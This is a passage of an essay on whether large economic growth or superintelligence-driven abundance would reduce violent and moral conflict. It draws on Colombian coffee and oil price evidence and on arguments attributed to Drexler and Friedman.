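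| | Coffee | Oil |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Fell 68 percent, 1997–2003 | Rose 137 percent, 1998–2005 |
| Effect on the local economy | Lower wages and fewer hours of work | More revenue for local government |
| Extra violence in producing areas | 18 percent more guerrilla attacks, 31 percent more paramilitary attacks, 22 percent more clashes, 14 percent more deaths | 14 percent more paramilitary attacks, and more kidnappings of politicians and other leaders |

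Growing coffee takes many workers, so farm workers had less to lose by joining an armed group when its price fell, and more when it rose. Oil needs few workers, so a higher price barely raises wages but gives armed groups more to steal. In an earlier draft, Dube and Vargas (2009) describe how paramilitaries drilled into pipelines and sold the oil on the black market. In one case, the mayors of six oil towns gave a paramilitary group control of more than half of their budgets. Coal and gold followed the same pattern as oil, while sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco followed coffee's.

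Evidence from other countries supports the coffee result more than the oil result. *Civil War and Commodity Price Shocks* (2020) finds that falling commodity prices cause civil wars to break out in Africa, the Middle East, Latin America and Asia. The effect is especially strong for farm, forest and fishery products, but is not statistically significant for minerals, metals, oil and gas. Oil wealth may therefore increase violence mainly where armed groups are already strong enough to seize it, as they were in Colombia.

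Wealth from superintelligence would probably affect conflict more as oil wealth does than as coffee wealth does, because machines would do most of the work and wages would no longer give people a reason not to fight. Governments could pay everyone a dividend instead, but this would discourage fighting only if people who fought stood to lose it. Even that might not help if machines also did the fighting, because armed groups would no longer need recruits.

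### Four and a half doublings

This history is a poor test of Drexler's argument in one important respect. American incomes doubled about once every forty years between 1820 and 2000, so no generation faced the single large step he has in mind. Nobody in 1820 could offer a rival a 22-fold gain in return for an agreement. The failure of past growth to end old quarrels therefore doesn't show that a much larger and faster expansion would fail too. For the same reason, past growth isn't strong evidence that abundance would succeed.

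Schools, courts, voting rights and public insurance developed over the same period, and it is hard to separate their effects from those of income. Friedman counts the British welfare reforms of the 1940s as an example of what growth makes possible. Growth may have made those reforms easier to agree on, but Parliament still had to decide who would pay and who would benefit.

People who are some twenty times richer than their ancestors still argue bitterly over immigration and abortion, and the world's values drifted apart during four decades of growth. Those who expect abundance to end conflicts over values have to explain both facts. They could say that people still argue because too much of the growth went to too few, which fits Friedman's account of the United States since the 1970s. But the richest voters have gained most from growth, and they gave social issues the most weight in the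 survey by Enke and colleagues.

People who grew up during fast growth are less likely to see others' gains as losses, and higher coffee prices brought less violence. Sceptics have to explain both findings. If they credit education and good institutions for the tolerance of rich countries, abundance could still help to pay for both. Moral conflicts also differ in how serious they are. Europeans once fought wars over religion, while voters in today's rich democracies mostly fight over morals at elections. A man who votes against his neighbours' way of life is still in conflict with them, but they are much safer than if he wanted to drive them out.
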